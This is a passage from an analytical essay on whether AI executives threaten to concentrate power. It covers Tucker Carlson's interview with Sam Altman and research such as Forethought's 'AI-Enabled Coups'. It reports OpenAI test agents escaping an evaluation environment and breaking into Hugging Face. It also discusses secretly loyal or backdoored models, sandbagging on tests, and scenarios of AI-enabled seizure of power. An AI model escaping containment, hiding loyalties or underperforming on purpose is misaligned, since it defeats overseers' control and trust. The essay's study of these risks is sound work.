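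Such a law would help against a government that searched people's chats for signs of dissent, but not against one that used AI to watch cameras, write propaganda or replace reluctant soldiers, which is what most people mean by totalitarian control. It also wouldn't stop OpenAI from keeping the conversations. The company would benefit, since users would trust ChatGPT with more secrets and OpenAI would have fewer subpoenas to answer. That doesn't make the law a bad idea, but Altman had been asked about tyranny, and his proposal dealt only with confidentiality.

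Carlson pressed Altman on whether OpenAI could sell what users typed. Altman said the privacy policy forbade it and that he didn't think it was legal, then conceded that there might be exceptions. He promised to double-check whether the company shared users' information for any reason other than to comply with a subpoena.

### The death of Suchir Balaji

Carlson also asked whether OpenAI had ever taken copyrighted material without paying for it. Altman said that the company trained on publicly available information and that ChatGPT was very cautious about reproducing songs. This did not answer the question, because publicly available material, such as a newspaper article, can still be under copyright.

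Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, had raised the same issue. He left the company in August 2024 after four years and told The New York Times that October that OpenAI was breaking copyright law. He died the following month in his San Francisco apartment, aged 26. Carlson dropped the copyright question and said that Balaji had "wound up murdered."

Carlson had concluded long before the interview that Balaji was murdered. In January 2025 he interviewed Balaji's mother, Poornima Ramarao, for an episode of The Tucker Carlson Show titled *Mother of Likely Murdered OpenAI Whistleblower Reveals All*. In the Altman interview, he cited signs of a struggle, blood in more than one room, cut security-camera wires, a takeout order and the lack of a note. He told Altman that Ramarao believed Altman had ordered the killing, but insisted that he was not making that accusation himself. Altman said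 the death looked like a suicide to him. He said the early information had seemed suspicious to him too, but a later, more detailed report changed his mind. He also said he had offered to speak to Ramarao and she had declined.

The official evidence strongly supports suicide. The San Francisco Office of the Chief Medical Examiner's *Cause and Manner of Death Report* (2025) records a deadbolted front door, no other way into the apartment, and no sign of forced entry or disturbance. Balaji had bought the gun himself, and tests matched it to the bullet. The police investigated separately and closed the case in February 2025, according to *San Francisco police officially rule OpenAI whistleblower Suchir Balaji’s death a suicide* (Schwartz and Garfinkle, 2025). So Carlson was wrong to say that the city had refused to look beyond its first ruling.

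The police also had footage from working cameras, regardless of what had happened to any particular wire. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Whistleblower’s Death Ruled a Suicide by Autopsy Report* (2025) reports that the footage and the building's key-fob records confirmed that nobody else had entered the apartment during the period in question. The San Francisco Standard later reviewed police body-camera video and found the blood largely confined to the bathroom, according to Hoodline's *New Evidence Rattles OpenAI Whistleblower Death Story In San Francisco* (2026).

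Balaji's parents still reject the finding. They have hired a former FBI agent and commissioned an independent autopsy, and in May 2026 they were trying to have the official ruling changed to "undetermined," according to Wang (2026), in *Parents of OpenAI whistleblower intensify dispute over suicide ruling*. They have every right to ask for more records. But Carlson offered no evidence connecting Altman to the death, and by raising it he let Altman avoid the question about copyright.

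### The "catechism" and the Model Spec

Near the end of the interview, Carlson told Altman that AI was "obviously a religion," since people assume it is more powerful than they are and look to it for guidance. He said religions at least have a catechism that publicly states what they are for and against. ChatGPT also stood for something, he argued, but because it didn't admit what, it guided people "in a kind of stealthy way" toward conclusions they might not notice they were reaching. He asked why OpenAI would not publish its preferences.

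Carlson's demand for openness doesn't depend on his comparison of AI to a religion, which uses a definition broad enough to include a good cardiologist. Altman had unintentionally supported that demand a few minutes earlier, when he observed that people were picking up the rhythm of chatbots in their own speech and writing, even their frequent use of dashes. Nobody at OpenAI had planned that. If a product can unintentionally change how people write, its users have good reason to ask how it might be used to influence them deliberately.

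Altman replied that the Model Spec already did what Carlson wanted. The core of the document, which OpenAI first published in 2024, is a "chain of command" that sets which instructions a model should follow when they conflict. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of developers who build products on its models, then those of users. Neither developers nor users can override the hard rules, which mostly forbid help with catastrophes, physical harm and lawbreaking. Everything else is a default that somebody can change. For example, ChatGPT avoids abuse by default, but a user who asks it for insults should normally get them.

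The Model Spec also contains worked examples. In one, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan, and counts it as a violation if the model first demands an ethical justification. Many doctors and clergy would disagree. The example shows that the Model Spec takes moral positions. In this case, OpenAI puts the user's freedom ahead of other people's disapproval.

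Some of OpenAI's promises address Carlson's fear that ChatGPT could steer users without their noticing. The company promises never to deliberately compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through the standing instructions it gives the model, and to design responses to benefit users rather than to bring in revenue. But one of the three goals in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is to maintain the company's "license to operate" by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. This makes it clear that the rules partly serve OpenAI, and is more candid than most corporate codes.

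OpenAI has given a fuller answer than Altman did about who decides its models' rules. Any employee can propose changes, dozens have written parts of the text, and a group drawn from departments such as research, policy, legal and communications approves the final version. The company collects public comments, but the public has no vote. OpenAI says it doesn't want models to use the company's idea of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." But deciding which rules no user may override also requires moral judgments, though on fewer questions.

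Publishing the rules does not guarantee that the models follow them, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully do so. It also says the public version may leave out details, but promises that nothing omitted would contradict the published rules. It has released test scenarios that outsiders can use to look for failures. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, a critique on LessWrong, raises the more serious worry that a fine public document would be "cold comfort" if OpenAI had a different, self-serving one for internal models. Outsiders cannot question an internal model and compare its answers with the published rules, as they can with ChatGPT.

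Carlson didn't quote any rules from the Model Spec, which had been public for more than a year, so Altman could keep referring him to the document without having to defend anything in it.

### How the interview spread

Within hours, Musk responded to coverage of Altman's comments about Balaji by posting "He was murdered" on X. Lichtenberg and Roytburg (2025) contrast his post with the official findings in *Elon Musk escalates feud with Sam Altman by reviving baseless conspiracy theory*.

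Other coverage concentrated on Altman's state of mind. Roytburg (2025) described him as at times a "Frankenstein-esque figure, haunted by the scale of his creation," and highlighted his remark that he hadn't slept well since ChatGPT launched. But Altman was responding to Carlson, who had complained that he seemed "totally unbothered," said he was trying to reach the "angst filled Sam Altman," and asked him to describe a moment of torment. Under such questioning, an executive looks heartless if he stays calm and guilty if he admits to sleeping badly, so either response is weak evidence about his character.

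Pirate Wires, by contrast, called the five minutes on Balaji an entertaining "sidebar" to a more interesting argument about whose morality AI should follow. Its writer could not decide whether to root for Carlson or Altman.

The unsigned introduction to the transcript on Scraps from the Loft is much more hostile. It accuses Altman of building "a new god while insisting it's just mathematics" and treats the cut wires as an established fact that he failed to explain. It also says he repeatedly insisted that he is "just a tech nerd," but he called himself a tech nerd only once, without the "just," while explaining why he saw nothing divine in the technology.

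On November 16, 2025, the Tucker Carlson Network uploaded part of the interview to YouTube as *Sam Altman’s Dystopian Vision to Replace God With AI*. Altman had described no such vision. He said that nothing about AI felt divine or spiritual to him, that he believed in something beyond what physics can explain, and that ChatGPT was a tool for its users. It was Carlson who called AI a religion, but someone who saw only his network's title would think Altman had announced a plan to replace God.

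By the summer of 2026, Carlson was planning a new political party, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *‘All I Have Is the Power to Talk and Be Heard’*. He gains from a dramatic confrontation even if it yields no information.

### Friendlier and better-informed interviewers

Few, if any, populist hosts besides Carlson appear to have conducted a hostile interview with the head of a frontier AI company in 2025 or 2026. Carlson has also interviewed AI critics such as Soares, with whom he had less to disagree about. AI executives more often talk to sympathetic podcasters or to journalists who cover the industry.

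In July 2025 Altman appeared with the popular podcaster Theo Von, who was worried about human purpose in a world of capable machines. Altman agreed with almost all of Von's doubts but also offered a hopeful vision, according to Lichtenberg (2025). So Altman will discuss dark possibilities with a host who likes him. Carlson also demanded to know which people had decided, and he repeated the question until Altman named himself. Experts seldom ask such a simple question, perhaps because they already know roughly how a company trains a model and no longer find the arrangement strange.

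Expertise helps an interviewer ask follow-up questions. When the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Altman before an audience in October 2025, they discussed why Altman worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. Carlson could have pursued the same subject after Altman's story about the dashes, but he returned to religion.

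Amodei's closest equivalent to the Carlson interview was one with the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz on July 30, 2025. Huang had accused Amodei of thinking AI so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it. This resembles the populist charge, but Huang belongs to the same supposed elite. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei angrily called the accusation an outrageous lie. He would have said this whether he was sincere or lying, and a podcast interviewer can't demand Anthropic's internal emails, so Kantrowitz could learn no more about Amodei's motives than Carlson did about Altman's.

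Interviews are more useful for getting executives to commit to positions that others can attack. Asked again about the strain of his job a year after meeting Carlson, Altman said, "You get used to anything," according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). He also said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, a standard that critics can hold him to.

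In October 2026, Altman told Politico that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm from it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). Most people accept some harm from cars and medicines, so the principle isn't outrageous. But legislatures and regulators set the limits on that harm, and Carlson's simplest question, who decided, is the right one to ask about the limits for AI.

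## How AI executives answer the charge

Carlson chose the questions he asked Altman, but executives can choose what to address when they write essays or talk to friendlier hosts. In those settings, they have made four main defenses. Some say that AI gives power to everyone who uses it. Others say that careful people should build it before careless ones do, or that competition will keep any one company from ruling. Huang, when he ran NVIDIA, said that the frightening predictions about AI were wrong.

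### Power for every user

The first defense is that AI should "maximize human empowerment," as Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026. They treat this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people.

Altman gave Carlson a short version of the same idea, which he had already developed more fully on his blog. In February 2025 he wrote that AI could upset the balance of power between capital and labor. He floated a "compute budget," an allowance of computing power that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI, though he thought that making AI very cheap might have the same effect. That June he proposed that the industry solve alignment first, then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person,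 company or country.

This argument has a lot of merit. Rich people and large organizations owe part of their power to the experts they can afford. A tenant who receives a wrongful eviction notice often has no lawyer, while her landlord does. If she can get competent legal advice for a few dollars, the landlord loses an advantage, whatever Altman's motives for selling it.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, heads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, which studies how free societies could keep their freedoms as AI transforms them. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), which he wrote in his own name rather than the company's, Ball argues that power is out of balance if individuals lack "broad access and control" over the tools they use to express their freedom. ChatGPT subscribers have access, but they have little control because somebody else directs the tool.

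Access is also limited. Konwinski (2026) writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, and that the universities behind many of the original breakthroughs can hardly use the most advanced systems. Paying customers don't get the best models either. When Fortune interviewed Altman in September 2026, OpenAI had not yet released the system that had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

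Ball also has a deeper fear, shared by Amodei, that AI could end ordinary people's leverage over the powerful. Better access would not remove this fear. If machines enforced a ruler's orders and did the paperwork, and data centers produced the revenue, the ruler would no longer have to bargain with anyone. People could then lose their say, he writes, "even if the routine of voting for our representatives is maintained."

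A better chatbot wouldn't restore people's political influence, because a ruler wouldn't need what they produced with it. Sam Altman's proposed compute budget might help if people legally owned their share and could sell or withhold it. The share's value would still depend on whoever had to honor that ownership, so the problem of who controls the computers would remain.

Ball thinks a world in which any malicious person can easily harm millions is also out of balance, so he doesn't conclude that everybody should have unrestricted AI. But if some abilities are too dangerous to give everybody, somebody has to decide which ones, and at present the companies mostly do.

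### The careful builder

Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They reasoned that powerful AI was coming whether or not they took part, so developers who worried about its dangers should be among the leaders. From that position, they hoped to study how the most capable models fail and to set an example that competitors would feel pressure to follow, which Amodei calls a "race to the top."

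Some evidence supports the last part. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models, and within a year OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies. Following such a policy when a competitor is ahead is harder than publishing it, but a published policy gives outsiders a standard to cite.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that nobody knows whether its institutions are mature enough to use it. He also ranks those who might abuse AI to dominate others. After authoritarian governments, he names "AI companies themselves" as the next tier of risk, in a passage quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

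His reasons are that the companies control large data centers, train the best models and know most about how to use them, and that some of them are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. He warns that they could use their products to "brainwash" those customers. The main things they lack, in his view, are the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent things like fraud, can handle the problem. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to do certain things, such as stockpile military hardware or use their AI for propaganda in their own favor.

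Much of this is the elite-power message in calmer language, from one of the men accused. It is more useful than Bannon's version because a legislator could turn the list into rules. The same items are weak as promises, since a company can usually revise its promises to the public without asking the public.

Amodei also attributes much of his position to luck. Fortune (2026) reported that he said on an Indian podcast that there was "a certain randomness" to who ended up leading AI companies, and that power had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident." If he is right, the public has no particular reason to expect the people in charge to be careful.

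A bigger problem with the founding wager is that every competitor can make it. People who feared a reckless race have done so three times, each time adding another company to the race. Musk, Altman and others started OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google to develop AI safely. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and Musk started xAI after losing faith in OpenAI.

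Quartz drew a similar conclusion from Amodei's essay, that the prize is so tempting that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow it down. In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, Ben Rhodes (2026), a former deputy national security adviser to Barack Obama, describes the result as a circle of excuses. He writes that AI executives say only the government can slow them down, while the government says the market will set the pace, and that both say they could not stop anyway because of China.

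The wager makes more sense for a single company than for the industry. If Anthropic alone closed, OpenAI and Google would carry on and probably hire its engineers. But when every company reasons this way, together they may build something each would have preferred to delay. The usual remedy is a rule that binds every company. Amodei has asked for one, with independent evaluators checking companies against common safety standards, and both he and Altman have recently supported slowing down or pausing in some circumstances. A critic can therefore judge Anthropic's sincerity by how hard it works for binding rules, including rules that would cost it money. Even then, Torres could fairly reply that a careful company still hasn't asked for the public's consent.

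### Rivals as a safeguard

When OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best protection against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, so that no small group would have superhuman abilities to itself. He was particularly worried about Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. According to *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), Musk first took up AI to fight the "successionism" of Google's co-founder Larry Page, the belief that machines may rightly take humanity's place.

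Musk used the argument again for his next AI company, xAI. In April 2023, he said on Carlson's Fox News program that he would create a "third option" to compete with Google and with OpenAI, which had by then become close to Microsoft. He announced the company that July. Altman and Brockman, his opponents in court, now make much the same case. They write in their November essay that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power."

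Competition restrains these companies. A customer who dislikes one chatbot's rules can switch to another, and an engineer who objects to an order can find a well-paid job at a nearby competitor. Competitors also have a strong incentive to publicize one another's faults, as Altman and Musk have often done. None of these restraints would work if a single company owned all the frontier models.

This answer is weak against people who object to oligarchs, however, because an oligarchy is rule by a few, who have often been rivals. In his essay, Ball treats control by one company and control by a few as similar dangers, writing that no "company or oligopoly" should control the economy. A frontier model costs billions of dollars, so hardly anyone can compete. Even the companies that do compete have financial ties. Google has invested billions in Anthropic, and NVIDIA sells chips to almost all of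 them.

Companies that compete fiercely for customers can also want the same things from the state, such as low taxes and quick permits for data centers. Competition sometimes even weakens the effect of a good decision, because if one company refuses to help a government spy on its citizens, another can take the contract.

Musk's defense also works only while the race stays close, and he can't guarantee that it will. OpenAI and others are pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design and build the next generation of models with little human help. Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts fear an "intelligence explosion," in which AI systems quickly outrun people's ability to control them. If one company achieved recursive self-improvement a few months before the others and could still direct its models, its small lead might grow until its competitors no longer mattered.

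### Huang's "0% chance"

In September 2026, two months before he left NVIDIA, Jensen Huang told CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending by 2030. According to *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026), he called the people who predicted it irresponsible and said they must have ulterior reasons, though he did not know what these were. A few days later, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’* (Ruberry, 2026) quoted him as saying that fears of AI's existential threats were "not grounded on science."

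Huang considers AI safety mainly an engineering problem and wants AI companies to spend their effort on testing and verification instead of frightening people. He would hold them to existing laws until lawmakers know what new rules they need. He also suspects that the industry's warnings have a hidden purpose, saying the companies are "actually not asking for more laws" but "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have."

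He was talking about extinction, which isn't Bannon's or Hightower's main accusation against the executives. But he had already addressed the idea of godlike AI in January 2026, when he said on the technology podcast No Priors that a "God AI" might exist someday, on a biblical time scale. If he is right, the populist charge is much weaker. Altman and Amodei would be rich men with a useful product, and courts and regulators could handle them like any others.

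Many people building the technology disagree with Huang. OpenAI treats the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" and has raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down to study them. Fortune reported that in September 2026 OpenAI admitted it did not yet know how to safely do everything it planned. These companies may exaggerate, but a claim that the risk is exactly zero needs at least as much evidence as a high estimate, and Huang offered none in the remarks Hong quoted.

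Recent events also count against Huang. Altman told Fortune that he hadn't expected the Navier–Stokes result so soon. In July 2026 OpenAI's test agents escaped the closed environment where the company was evaluating them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that AI developers use to share models. Altman called it OpenAI's biggest wake-up call. The escape was an observed failure of control, so fears based on it have some grounding in science, even though it was a long way from the end of the world. Huang had reportedly called OpenAI's Astra model AGI. That makes the biblical time scale harder to believe, though it doesn't strictly contradict his remark about God AI, since an AI would need far less ability to match people than to rule them.

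Huang had an obvious ulterior motive, because NVIDIA sold AI chips and a slowdown would have cut its sales. Altman and Amodei might also gain from alarm if it led to rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow.

The independent evaluators Amodei wants would add a duty for the companies and remove none. If Huang is right that the companies want relief from laws, the most likely one is competition law, because an agreement among rivals to slow down could look like a cartel. A legislator could reasonably grant a narrow exemption for safety, though Huang could reasonably worry that it would widen.

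Even if Huang were entirely right, part of the charge would remain, because a company could use a chatbot to sway an election without superintelligence.

### "The Silent Consensus"

Ball said in a lecture at Harvard on October 22, 2026, that the AI industry had largely accepted a future in which machines surpass human intelligence and gradually take control of companies and governments. He later adapted the lecture for OpenAI's website as *The Silent Consensus* (2026). In his account, researchers mostly agree that AI will become better suited than people to run such institutions. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said they agree "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," not because they think it is good.

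People could lose control to AI without anyone plotting it. If a company run by AI makes decisions faster and more cheaply than its competitors, their boards can hand more decisions to AI or keep people in charge and lose customers. A government that fears a quicker enemy faces a similar choice. After enough of these decisions, AI might govern even if people kept their titles, and the executives whom Carlson accuses of ruling everyone would have lost power too.

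Ball "despises" the consensus. His main evidence against it is that if someone had described today's AI systems to its adherents five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there has been. That is a fair point about the speed of change, but it doesn't show where the change will end. Ball admitted that he might be wrong, and said that if autonomous AI companies start to beat human ones, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window."

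The Crimson's report mentions no survey supporting his description of what the industry believes. Teslo heard similar views in San Francisco, including from someone building AI at a large lab, but she had lived there for only three weeks. Altman, however, called giving AI control a "terrible idea," according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Amodei has also disavowed it, though Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, doubts his sincerity.

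### Where the defenses collide

Musk has sounded less sure than Altman that people should stay in charge. Teslo reports that he has called the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader." A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. If he meant it seriously, Musk has moved a long way toward the views of Page, whom he entered AI to oppose.

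Amodei and Ball disagree about what people can still choose. In his essay, Amodei calls humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI "inevitable," and Anthropic's founding bet depends on a similar assumption. Ball told his Harvard audience that he detested "the sense of inevitability." They could both be right, because powerful AI might be certain to arrive while people still decide whether to let it run their institutions. But an executive who says nobody can stop the technology will have trouble persuading voters that they still have that choice.

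Altman's positions are also in tension with each other. He and Brockman praise competition for preventing a concentration of power, yet Altman told Fortune that AI companies need common standards and that the United States and China should cooperate on safety rules. Airlines compete on fares and share what they learn from crashes under aviation authorities that can ground a plane, whereas Altman wants AI companies to coordinate before any authority has comparable power over their models.

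## Safety research on how a small group could take power with AI

Amodei and Ball both fear that AI could mean that powerful people no longer need anyone else. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report published by the Oxford research nonprofit Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a very small group, or even one person, could seize control of a state by using AI in place of human supporters. They think the heads of frontier AI companies, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to do this.

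The April 2025 paper "AI-Enabled Coups" is about AI that beats the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and that can run robots good enough to replace soldiers. The paper describes such AI as far beyond the systems available then, but says it might arrive within five or ten years. It makes no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power, and it doesn't accuse any particular executive of wanting to.

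### Why rulers need other people

Davidson and colleagues start from the leverage Amodei described. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse his orders. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers avoided using force, and lawmakers got inside and voted down the decree within hours.

Officials who refuse an order don't always stop it. Davidson and colleagues cite the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when Richard Nixon's attorney general and his deputy left office rather than fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The next official in line fired the prosecutor, but the departures alarmed the country and hastened Nixon's fall.

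Established democracies have almost no military coups, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, but robot soldiers would have whatever loyalties their makers gave them.

### AI workforces loyal to one leader

Davidson and colleagues use "singular loyalty" to describe an AI system that openly puts the orders of one person or a small group above everything else. They don't expect this kind of loyalty by default, since armies and ministries would face pressure to buy systems that follow the law. They worry about what happens when leaders push for systems loyal to themselves instead.

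In one of their scenarios, an army replaces soldiers with robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state demands that the robots obey him because he is commander in chief. The developers train them to follow both him and the law but never settle which takes priority, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out his illegal orders.

At an AI company, the trouble could start more innocently. Managers want AI systems that do engineering work to follow any legal instruction, because extra ethical rules would make them less productive. Such systems would also follow sinister instructions that are legal, and Davidson and colleagues think these might include training the next model to favor the boss.

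Writing better rules is hard because leaders have legitimate authority. If a president and a court disagree about what the constitution allows, a robot has to follow one of them. It may also have little information about the situation, and its commander could give it false reports. Generals might reasonably distrust a weapon that judges which orders are lawful, but without that ability it would be very useful in a coup.

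Some recent evidence suggests that today's models already favor the executive they report to. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight frontier models advised a fictional company on investments that cost money now and pay off later. Over 5,757 trials, the models acted to benefit the personal incentives of the chief executive they reported to, and the researchers ruled out explanations such as how close the company was to an earnings target. Slanting investment advice is far less serious than helping someone seize power, but the reporting line seems to have been enough to produce the slant, which casts some doubt on the assumption that AI won't be loyal by default.

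### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. Like a spy, the system would do its official job well while working for someone else. Researchers have already trained models that behave normally until a particular cue appears and then do something harmful. Davidson and colleagues consider a more capable system that would look for ways to advance its master's interests in situations nobody planned for.

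They thought in 2025 that it would be very hard to make a prominent model secretly loyal without anyone noticing, because many people would have to do a lot of technical work. That protection disappears if AI systems do the work. A chief executive whose AI engineers obeyed only him could have them build a secretly loyal model, which would help build the next one. Eventually defense contractors might use a descendant of these models to design drones. If an army inspected the drones before buying them, it would be checking years after the first loyal model was built, and the drones would have been designed to pass.

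Davidson and colleagues want auditors to have access to a model's training data. They cite an experiment in which teams with that access discovered a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model missed it. But if one company is far ahead of everybody else, perhaps nobody outside it will have the skill to use the data.

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) found that some AI systems play down their own creators' controversies more than other companies'. The paper contrasts this with the companies' promises, such as Anthropic's statement that Claude should not privilege the company's interests. A model could pick up this bias from training without anyone intending it, and no model in the study was scheming. Still, a user who asks a chatbot about the company that made it may get a flattering answer without realizing it.

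### Exclusive access

Loyal AI systems are most dangerous once governments and armies depend on them. Davidson and colleagues also describe a danger that could come earlier, if a few people have far better AI than everyone else and use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons.

They expect this gap to open partly because so few organizations can afford to train frontier models. Governments might also merge the leading companies into one national project for security. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026).

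Access could narrow inside a company too. Many employees can use their company's newest models today because they need them for research. Once AI does the research, they will no longer need that access, and the company will have a good reason to restrict it to prevent theft or misuse. The chief executive could exempt himself by saying that the best model makes him more productive. Employees who objected would find it hard to stop him.

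Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos shows how restrictions on access to a model can begin for good reasons. In April 2026 the company decided the model was too good at hacking for public release. It gave Mythos to selected organizations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. That was probably sensible, but it meant that a private company chose who could defend themselves first. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, so the selected organizations' advantage lasted about two months.

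Apollo Research, then a nonprofit, argues in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that AI companies will first use their most advanced systems internally. A company could then accumulate power, intentionally or not, without outsiders detecting it. Davidson and colleagues add that no law at the time required companies to disclose what their internal models could do, and that a secretly loyal model could deliberately underperform when tested.

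### A four-month lead in numbers

Davidson and colleagues use figures to show how one company's lead might become a lead over everyone, starting with an estimate of the largest AI company's computing power in 2030.

1. The company has the equivalent of 100 million H100s, an NVIDIA chip that came out in 2022. Each can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and the company gets about 40 percent of that in practice. The total is roughly 10²³ calculations a second.
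2. Estimates of the human brain's computing power run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ calculations a second. If AI gets as much thinking out of each calculation as a brain does, the company can run between 1 million and 10 billion copies at human speed.
3. An AI can work all 8,760 hours in a year, and an average American works about 1,800. Multiplying the copies by nearly five gives the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers.

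About 20 million people worldwide work full-time in research and development. The company would have 2,500 times as many researchers as the rest of the world at the top of the range, and a quarter as many at the bottom. Even the low end would be an extraordinary laboratory, though it might not be enough to overpower anyone. Davidson and colleagues think the upper end is more plausible, because recent AI progress suggests a low figure for the brain and because AI will probably become more efficient. They also assume that the company uses every chip for its own projects and none for paying customers.

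Davidson estimated a 40 percent chance that in the four months after AI takes over AI research completely, better software alone would produce three years' worth of ordinary progress. If that happened, a company with a four-month lead, which hardly matters at the usual pace, would be three years of ordinary progress ahead when AI took over its competitor's research. Three years is about the gap between GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page, and ChatGPT.

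The competitor would then speed up too, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, explains why it might still not catch up. If two companies both double their abilities every year and one is three months behind, the leader stays about 19 percent ahead indefinitely. But if each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the lead grows. Say the leader's first doubling takes twelve months, the next six and the next three, and the follower does the same three months later. The leader begins 12.5 percent ahead. It is twice as capable as the follower after 21 months, and three times as capable six weeks later.

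That acceleration can't last long, because the leading company would eventually run short of chips, electricity or time to run experiments, and its competitor would begin to close the gap. The danger depends on what the company does before then and who controls it. If AI has replaced the company's researchers and only the chief executive can use the best model, he in effect has the company's workforce to himself. He could use it for hacking, weapons, political strategy or making money. The world pays about $50 trillion a year for human labor, and a company whose machines could do most of that work could hope to collect much of that money.

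### Routes for executives, presidents and generals

A company head has no army, so he would have to take over someone else's or build his own. In one of the report's stories, the American government merges the country's frontier AI work into a single project led by Dr. Nathan Reeves. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. When he begins to fear that the Pentagon will turn his technology into a weapon, his AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. The armed forces buy drones and tanks with this loyalty built in. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House.

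In another story, a company that dominates AI raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make tiny drones and attack key officials. Davidson and colleagues find it less plausible that an executive would begin by secretly building weapons, since factories are legal and antitrust cases take years.

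A head of state already has an army and a civil service. He could replace reluctant officials with AI, use cheap AI labor to watch the population, and apply rarely enforced laws only to his opponents. His party might win landslides by sending each voter AI-tailored messages. In the report's scenario, he then stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power, takes emergency powers and dissolves the legislature. Many of the early steps could be legal.

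Military officers might be able to stage a coup just by confusing their colleagues. Coups often succeed because everyone comes to believe they are succeeding, so nobody wants to be the last to resist. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army in which most officers consult the same AI adviser. A few officials with powerful hacking tools break into it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support. A coup can take very few people. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

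The report mentions but does not analyze a route to power that involves no violence or crime. A company with a lasting monopoly on advanced AI could grow faster than the rest of the economy until it owned most of the country. This is the closest scenario in the report to what Carlson and Kotkin describe. It is a very long way off, since Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* says no company today earns even 1 percent of the world's income.

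Other researchers think the steps might hardly matter. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), which cites Davidson and colleagues, warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controlled a superintelligence could subvert any political or military authority. A powerful enough superintelligence would make that possible, but the warning gives a government little idea of what to watch for. The slower scenarios are more useful because an official, an auditor or a general could block each step. Davidson and colleagues believe that precautions could make the risk very low if work on them starts early enough.

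### Losing power without a plot

Other researchers think most people could lose their power even if no one tried to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also need people in order to function, so they have to keep them fed, educated and fairly content. AI threatens both by making people less necessary, since strikes and boycotts also depend on someone needing the strikers' work or the boycotters' money.

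American workers receive about 60 percent of national income, a share that has hardly changed in a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Businesses grow and ship coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because they earn wages. If AI did the work, those wages would go to the owners of AI, or to nobody. Companies would then have less reason to make what ordinary people want and more reason to make what AI companies want, such as chips and power plants.

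None of this requires malice. Companies and armies would face the pressure that Ball described to let faster machines make decisions, because otherwise they would lose to a rival that did. Their leaders might go along even if they regretted it.

Taxing AI companies and sending everyone a check would protect people's incomes but could leave them with even less political power. Governments that live on their citizens' taxes need productive citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the payments would reverse this relationship, because citizens would depend on the state for their income, which would give it leverage over them. The state might also have machines in place of police officers who can refuse orders, and software that could predict a protest before it formed.

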